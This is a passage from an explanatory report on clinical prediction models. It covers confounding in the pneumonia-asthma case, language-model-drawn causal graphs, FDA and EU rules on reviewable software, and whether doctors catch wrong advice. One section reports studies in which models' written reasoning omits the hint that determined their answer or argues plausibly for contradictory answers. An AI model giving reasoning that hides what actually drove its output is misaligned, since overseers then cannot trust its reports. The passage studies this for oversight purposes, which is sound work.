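(share in hospital × risk in hospital) + (share at home × risk at home) = 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 25% = 8.8%

A doctor deciding where to treat a patient needs the 7% and the 25% separately. These are predictions under interventions, and a causal model that includes the place of treatment can provide both.

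The difference between the two figures is the number of deaths a hospital bed prevents, which is 18 per 100 patients with asthma and 11 per 100 patients without it. If the hospital has only 1,000 beds, 300 people die when it gives them to the patients with the higher predicted risk, and 230 die when it gives them to the patients with asthma.

Deleting the asthma term doesn't solve this. The model would then predict a risk of about 9.7% for all 2,000 patients, still far below the 25% that someone with asthma faces at home. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes software for editing such models, calls this deletion a conservative edit, because one might argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk.

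Similar gaps affect many medical models. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would do on a heart-lung machine. Every study used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to treat. The data don't show how those patients would have done without the machine.

### Adding the treatment is not enough

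The obvious remedy is to add treatment to the model as another variable. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests something close to this for the pneumonia model, and expects that asthma would then appear to raise the risk. This remedy works in the table above only because of the assumption that doctors ignored how ill each patient was.

Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no drugs" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but stopping the drugs would almost certainly not help her. People probably take them because of past high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out.

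Past high blood pressure is a common cause of both the treatment and the outcome. In the pneumonia example, the common cause is the severity of the illness. Suppose another 1,000 patients with asthma have pneumonia, half of them mild cases and half severe, and doctors send home mostly the mild cases.

| Pneumonia | Stayed in hospital | Deaths among them | Went home | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
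| Mild | 200 | 2 (1%) | 300 | 9 (3%) |
| Severe | 490 | 49 (10%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| All | 690 | 51 (7.4%) | 310 | 13 (4.2%) |

A model that includes the place of treatment but not severity will use the bottom row and conclude that home is safer. The correct calculation takes the risk for each level of severity and weights it by how common that level is among all the patients:

risk if everyone goes home = 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 40% = 21.5%

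risk if everyone stays in hospital = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

### Errors of structure and errors of number

An imprecise number would have done much less harm. Suppose the model includes severity but puts the risk of treating severe pneumonia at home at 20% instead of 40%. The risk of sending everyone home would then be 11.5%, and hospital would still be clearly better. The estimate would have to fall below 8% to reverse the advice.

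The 40% is very uncertain because only ten patients with severe pneumonia went home. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. But if the other figures are right, hospital is the better choice anywhere in that range. More data would narrow this interval, but in a model that leaves out severity, it would only narrow the interval around a wrong answer.

This fits Henrion and colleagues' advice to prioritize the right variables and links over precise probabilities. But leaving out a common cause does little harm if that cause barely affects the treatment or the outcome.

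Including every available variable is not a safe approach either. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a study of more than 17 million British health records in which current smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19. The model also included lung diseases, which smoking can cause, so it probably attributed some of the harm done by smoking to those diseases. The researchers had warned against interpreting the result causally, but France almost left smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

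### What the data have to contain

A causal model can estimate the effect of sending someone home only if some similar patients went home. The first pneumonia dataset has no such patients, because everyone in it was in hospital. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) and the 1997 paper both state the assumption the researchers had to make, that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home. This assumption was probably false for people with asthma.

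The data also have to include every important factor that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' survival. Nobody can confirm this from the data alone, so someone who knows how the doctors decided has to judge it.

In the second dataset, some patients did go home, but the results can still depend heavily on such assumptions. The neural network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients. Five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with 1.8% of the patients doctors sent home. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the paper's figures imply that three of the five dire outcomes were among them. If hospital care had halved the risk for those 132, sending them home would have led to six dire outcomes instead of three. The network's total would then have been eight, or 2.0%, slightly worse than the doctors' rate. Cooper and colleagues' estimate that the network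 could save about $1.5 billion a year assumes that hospital care made no difference to these patients. They state this assumption and call the analysis preliminary.

Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would remove the problem of common causes, but the 1997 paper rejects this as unethical because it would send some severely ill people home. It instead proposes giving randomly chosen doctors access to the model. The 2005 paper cites a similar controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which doctors who could see a model's predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming patients. But those doctors could still keep a patient with asthma in hospital, so the trial doesn't show that always following the model is safe.

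### What a language model can add

The 46 variables in the pneumonia data don't explain why doctors treat people with asthma so cautiously, but medical texts do. A language model trained on those texts may recognise that the asthma pattern reflects treatment, which is a good reason to let it challenge a risk model's output. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the graphs of a pneumonia model and look for surprising patterns. However, the asthma story is famous, so a language model that flags this graph may just be repeating the story from its training data.

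*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a test that is harder to pass from memory. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, then made 24 copies with a planted flaw, such as a reversed effect for an established risk factor. GPT-6 Astra examined each model three times. It could see only the model's predictions, and nobody told it that some models contained planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A conventional program found all 24, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

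GPT-6 Astra also raised many other objections. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them, and 60% failed. Most of those that failed described something that was in the model but too small to count, and 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't there. The language model also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models. Only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% for random pairs of variables and 28% for a shorter list from a conventional statistical scan.

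A language model's objection is therefore a good reason to investigate the probabilistic model, but not to override it immediately. Checking whether the pattern holds in later patients isn't enough, because the asthma pattern would persist as long as hospitals kept giving patients with asthma extra care. Investigators also need to find out how doctors treated the patients.

The broken-leg rule doesn't help either, because the pneumonia model already includes asthma. A language model may recognize that 8.8% is the wrong answer to the treatment question without being able to identify 25% as the right one.

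### Causal graphs drawn with language models

A language model could also help draw the causal graph. Nafar and colleagues kept the published arrows when they tested elicited probabilities, so their results don't show how well language models choose the arrows.

In *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* (2025), Cypko, Salim and colleagues had four clinicians build Bayesian networks for judging whether cancer of the larynx had spread to the lymph nodes. Their software searched guidelines and textbooks for relevant passages. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, used these passages to suggest variables and links, which the clinicians could accept or change. The researchers had also defined which types of variable could cause which others.

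Each clinician produced a network of 9 to 14 variables within an hour. Cypko and colleagues say that building a simplified network of 94 variables by hand can take a team 40 hours. But the most detailed of the four networks contained invalid causal links. Some came from the language model, which occasionally suggested links that the rules didn't permit, and others came from experienced clinicians who changed its suggestions. The two less experienced clinicians rarely changed anything, and most of their links were correct.

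The study is too limited to conclude that doctors should leave the suggestions alone. It included only four clinicians, and the less experienced ones built smaller networks, which have fewer places for errors. Cypko and colleagues also don't report what share of the links was correct, or how often an arrow pointed the wrong way. Their accuracy score of 0.9 measures how often the software found the right passage of text. Mixtral is also an old model, so a current one may do better.

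Even if most of its links were correct, a pneumonia graph that left out severity would still recommend the wrong treatment. Researchers should therefore also test the finished graph's treatment recommendations, preferably in cases where a randomised trial has already settled the right answer.

Until someone does that, it seems safer to have the language model only list everything that might have influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's survival. A doctor can then cross out the items that don't apply, because people will probably find it easier to reject a bad suggestion than to notice a missing one. The developers can then check whether the remaining items are in the data. If an important one is missing, they can calculate how strong its effect would have to be to reverse the advice.

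Deferring to a causal model on a treatment decision is reasonable if similar patients received each option, the doctors who chose the treatments agree that the model includes their main reasons, and its estimates match the results of any relevant trials. If one of these conditions fails, a language model can still report the risk under current care, but it should label the figure that way and not use it to recommend a treatment. An ordinary predictive model is enough for a diagnosis, such as whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, because the surgeon's choice of operation doesn't change the answer.

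## Can the decision be checked? The US test for decision support software

The pneumonia researchers chose a somewhat less accurate model because they could read it. Developers in the United States have a legal reason to do the same, because software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can review the basis of its advice.

### The statute and the 2026 guidance

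Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software qualifies if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives health professionals recommendations, or support, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
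- It lets the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" instead of relying primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that isn't legally binding. The agency issued the current version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version thought the agency had added conditions that aren't in the statute. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes that are more than minor.

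The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. In the FDA's view, such software directs the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it, and so fails the criterion about recommendations. But since January the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An official confirmed that this can cover a single risk score in the FDA's public March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The guidance gives examples but no method for deciding when only one answer is appropriate.

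For the ovarian patient, a program could qualify if it used the radiologist's written report, but not if it analysed the ultrasound image. Software that advises patients never qualifies, so MoBayes would be a device if it gave its diagnosis directly to the patient, even if it kept a clear record of its questions and probabilities. Software that gives urgent advice usually doesn't qualify either, because the doctor has no time to review the advice. The new policy can cover a program that predicts heart disease, but not the FDA's example of one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, as Epic's does, is also a device.

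### Three designs under the review criterion

FDA recommends that developers satisfy the review criterion by describing in plain language the software's inputs, its method, the data behind the method and the validation results. The software should also show the relevant facts about each patient and identify any that are missing.

One of the agency's examples, a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram, fails this test. It was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The doctor knows its purpose and overall performance, but not which facts it took from the patient's record, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

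The FDA has not ruled on the three designs below, so this is only how its guidance seems to apply to them.

A language model that reads the ovarian patient's notes and answers "60%" would probably fail the test for the same reasons as the mammogram program. It would have a better chance of passing if it followed a published guideline and quoted both the guideline's recommendation and the matching facts from the notes. The doctor could then check the recommendation without knowing how the model reached it. At the March briefing, the FDA official said that a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review, but did not say what would be sufficient.

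A language model that fills in a published score has the strongest case for passing the test. For the stroke score CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the doctor could see all seven items, the sentence in the notes that supports each one, the points and the studies behind them. The developer would still have to report how often the language model misreads an item.

When a language model fills in a Bayesian network, the doctor can see every variable and number, but the developer can't describe the data behind the numbers because there are none. The FDA also excludes from its lenient policy any program that bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. A language model's guess that guarding occurs in 75% of appendicitis cases seems to be that kind of information. A developer could solve this by replacing the guesses with published or counted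 frequencies.

Inaccurate software can qualify for the exemption. A calculator with the QRISK2 fault, for example, would have used a published and well-validated formula.

The agency is still deciding how to treat generative AI that does count as a device. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, which drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) says the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. A system that acts on an explicit model's output without a doctor would therefore rate as riskier than one that shows the same output to a doctor.

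### The European duties

In the United States, software may be exempt from device regulation if doctors can review its recommendations. The EU's AI Act instead requires something similar of every "high-risk" system. Developers must design the system so that users can interpret its output, and must tell users how accurate the system is and where it fails. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

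Most of these duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas, which include credit scoring and public benefits. The amendment postponed them to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and the original Act put medical devices in this group. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026.

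The amendment did not change the human oversight duties for the eight areas. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

### Four meanings of "auditable"

People call a system auditable when it has any of four properties, but a system can have some without the others.

| | Language model alone | Language model with a published score | Network filled in by a language model |
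|---|---|---|---|
| Others can repeat the calculation | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Each input has a known source | No | Yes, if the model quotes the notes | Patient's facts yes, probabilities no |
| People can dispute and change the assumptions | Only by instructing the model | Yes, but a changed score needs new validation | Yes |
| The explanation is the real cause of the output | Often not | For the calculation, not the reading | For the calculation, not the reading |

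A language model's judgment is hard to repeat because the model can give contradictory probabilities in separate conversations, as Filbry and colleagues found. In the two hybrids, the calculation is exact, but a second reading of the notes might produce different inputs, so the system should store the inputs it used.

The table assumes that the score is public, but some scores are trade secrets. The FDA applies the review criterion to proprietary software too, but asks only for a plain-language description, so a company could satisfy the agency without letting anyone repeat the calculation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court also allowed judges to consider a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, with warnings about its limits, although the company would not disclose how it weighted the factors.

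A model can have all four properties and still give bad advice. The asthma rule was easy to read, repeat and change, but somebody still had to notice that it was dangerous.

### Is the written reasoning the real reason?

A language model's written reasoning often leaves out what determined its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

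Such omissions may be rarer when nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. But this test detects a hidden bias only when the bias leads to contradictory answers, so it probably misses many omissions.

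All these models are old, but some of the newer models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 also gave users answers that contradicted their written reasoning. So a doctor who finds no mistake in a model's written reasoning can't conclude that the answer is based on it.

### A Bayesian network between the language model and the decision

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that explaining a language model's decision afterwards is the wrong approach. The usual tools build a second, simpler model that approximates the language model, so an applicant who challenges the explanation isn't challenging what produced the decision. The explanation can also change a lot when the input changes slightly. Leonelli proposes that experts and officials write down a Bayesian network before any case arrives. The language model would only extract facts for the network, and the network's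 calculation would produce the decision.

The paper illustrates this with a claim for unemployment benefit. The language model reports that the applicant is clearly unemployed but may have a regular income. The network treats this combination as unlikely, so the system asks the language model to look again at the evidence on income, such as bank statements. This time the language model finds no income, and the network calculates these probabilities:

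| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unemployed | 91% |
| Resident | 97% |
| Enough contributions | 88% |
| No regular income | 83% |
| **Eligible** | **87%** |

The table's 87% probability of eligibility looks wrong. If the law requires all four conditions, the applicant can't be more likely to meet all of them than to meet the least certain one, which has a probability of 83%. The 87% makes sense only if some people qualify without meeting every condition. The figures are illustrative, and Leonelli doesn't claim to have built the system, but a reader couldn't have found this discrepancy if the table had shown only the 87%.

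Leonelli also recommends that the network treat the language model's readings as evidence rather than as facts. Suppose 5% of unemployed applicants have a regular income, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the language model is four times as likely to report an income when there is one as when there isn't, a report of income raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. This limits the damage if the language model has misread a bank statement.

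The same step could be unfair to an unusual applicant. If she really has a freelance income, the network lowers the probability of a correct reading because most unemployed people don't have one. It could also lower the probability that she meets a condition just because similar people usually don't, which is worse for her. Legally, the decision depends on whether she herself meets the conditions. Asking the language model to recheck its reading only when it is surprising has a similar flaw, because this corrects errors that make an applicant look unusual but not those that make her look typical.

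Leonelli acknowledges that the reading step is unsolved. A language model may systematically miss the wording that shows a condition is met, and the network's structure would not reveal this. Leonelli also warns that a badly designed network produces coherent records that officials may trust more than a language model's bare answer.

### IDEA: judgments that people can edit

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that extracts a language model's judgment into a formula. Like BIRD, it fits the formula to the language model's verbal ratings of combinations of factors. BIRD gives each phrase a fixed percentage, while IDEA estimates the percentages and the formula's weights together. IDEA also includes terms for pairs of factors and fills in missing factors by sampling plausible combinations from the language model.

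On five sets of yes-or-no decisions, IDEA with the small model Qwen3 32B was right 78.6% of the time on average. Qwen scored 73.2% when stating its own probabilities, and GPT-5.2 scored 77.9%. On the loan decisions, IDEA judged 68.9% of 1,000 German applicants correctly, but approving everyone would have scored 70%, because 700 of the applicants were good risks. He and colleagues call the probabilities calibrated, but, as with BIRD, they tested mainly whether the probabilities ranked pairs of cases as people did.

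The main advantage is that people can read and change the formula. In one example, stable employment raises the probability of approving a loan by 28 percentage points on average, and a good credit history raises it by 22. Setting the weight of credit history to zero raises one applicant's probability from 21.6% to 52.3%. Experts can also see which factors are missing. Three credit analysts listed nine factors and the language model listed seven, six of which matched the analysts'. The analysts' extra factors included the quality of the loan's guarantor, and adding the missing factors raised accuracy by 2.3 points.

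Telling three Qwen models to ignore a factor reduced its influence on their answers by only 6% to 43%, while IDEA removed it from the formula completely. However, that guarantee covers only the formula. The language model still sees the applicant's credit history when it reads or fills in the other factors, so a bad history could make it judge employment as less stable.

In a user study, experts reviewed 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong and added or removed factors in the formula. Their edits corrected 38 of the cases. When a language model that reasoned step by step was given the same feedback in words, it corrected 12. The study included only wrong decisions, so it doesn't show how many correct ones the edits would have reversed. A bank should test any edit on a separate set of past applicants before using it.

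### What stays hard to read

IDEA's results also show how much its decisions depend on the language model reading each case correctly. In a check of 150 cases from three of the five sets, Qwen3 32B classified a factor correctly as favourable, unfavourable or unknown 86.3% of the time. If errors are independent, it would get all six factors in a formula right in only about 41% of cases. Reading errors accounted for 32% of IDEA's wrong decisions with this model and 58% with the smallest one. People can inspect the formula, but they can't see how the language model produced its inputs. The practical remedy is to show the sentence behind each input so that a person can check it against the notes.

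A network can also be too large to review during a consultation, as QMR-DT is with its 40,740 arrows. The FDA advises developers to avoid information overload by showing the most relevant information first. Software could do that by listing the few findings that changed the probability most. For the ovarian patient, three lines are enough: 10% before any tests, 40% after the scan and 67% after the blood test. With a large network, a short list like this explains one patient's result but leaves unchecked the thousands of numbers that didn't affect it. Specialists have to review those before the hospital uses the network.

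### Do reviewers catch wrong advice?

The review criterion assumes that a doctor who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Experiments give little support for this. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

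Those explanations were highlighted areas on an image, which are harder to interpret than a short formula. But a visible formula can also make people worse at catching mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Participants who could see a model with only a few variables and their weights were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at correcting its large errors on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them.

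Neither experiment tested a doctor checking a language model's reading against the patient's notes, which should be easier. If a program gives the ovarian patient a 3% risk and lists the suspicious feature as absent, a doctor can find the error by looking at the scan report. A doctor who sees only the 3% has no clue that the feature was misread. An incorrect probability in the network is much harder to catch, because few doctors know whether guarding occurs in 60% or 75% of appendicitis cases.

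Developers can measure this before release by planting errors. They would give doctors some cases in which the software is right and others in which it has misread a fact, used a wrong probability or left out a disease. Some doctors would see only the answer and others would also see its basis. The test should count how often each group corrects the planted errors and how often it rejects good advice. The FDA may ask for usability testing if it doubts that doctors can review a program's advice, but it has no specific recommendations on what the testing should involve. If doctors rarely catch a certain kind of error, the developers have to prevent it another way, such as by checking the network's probabilities against patient records.
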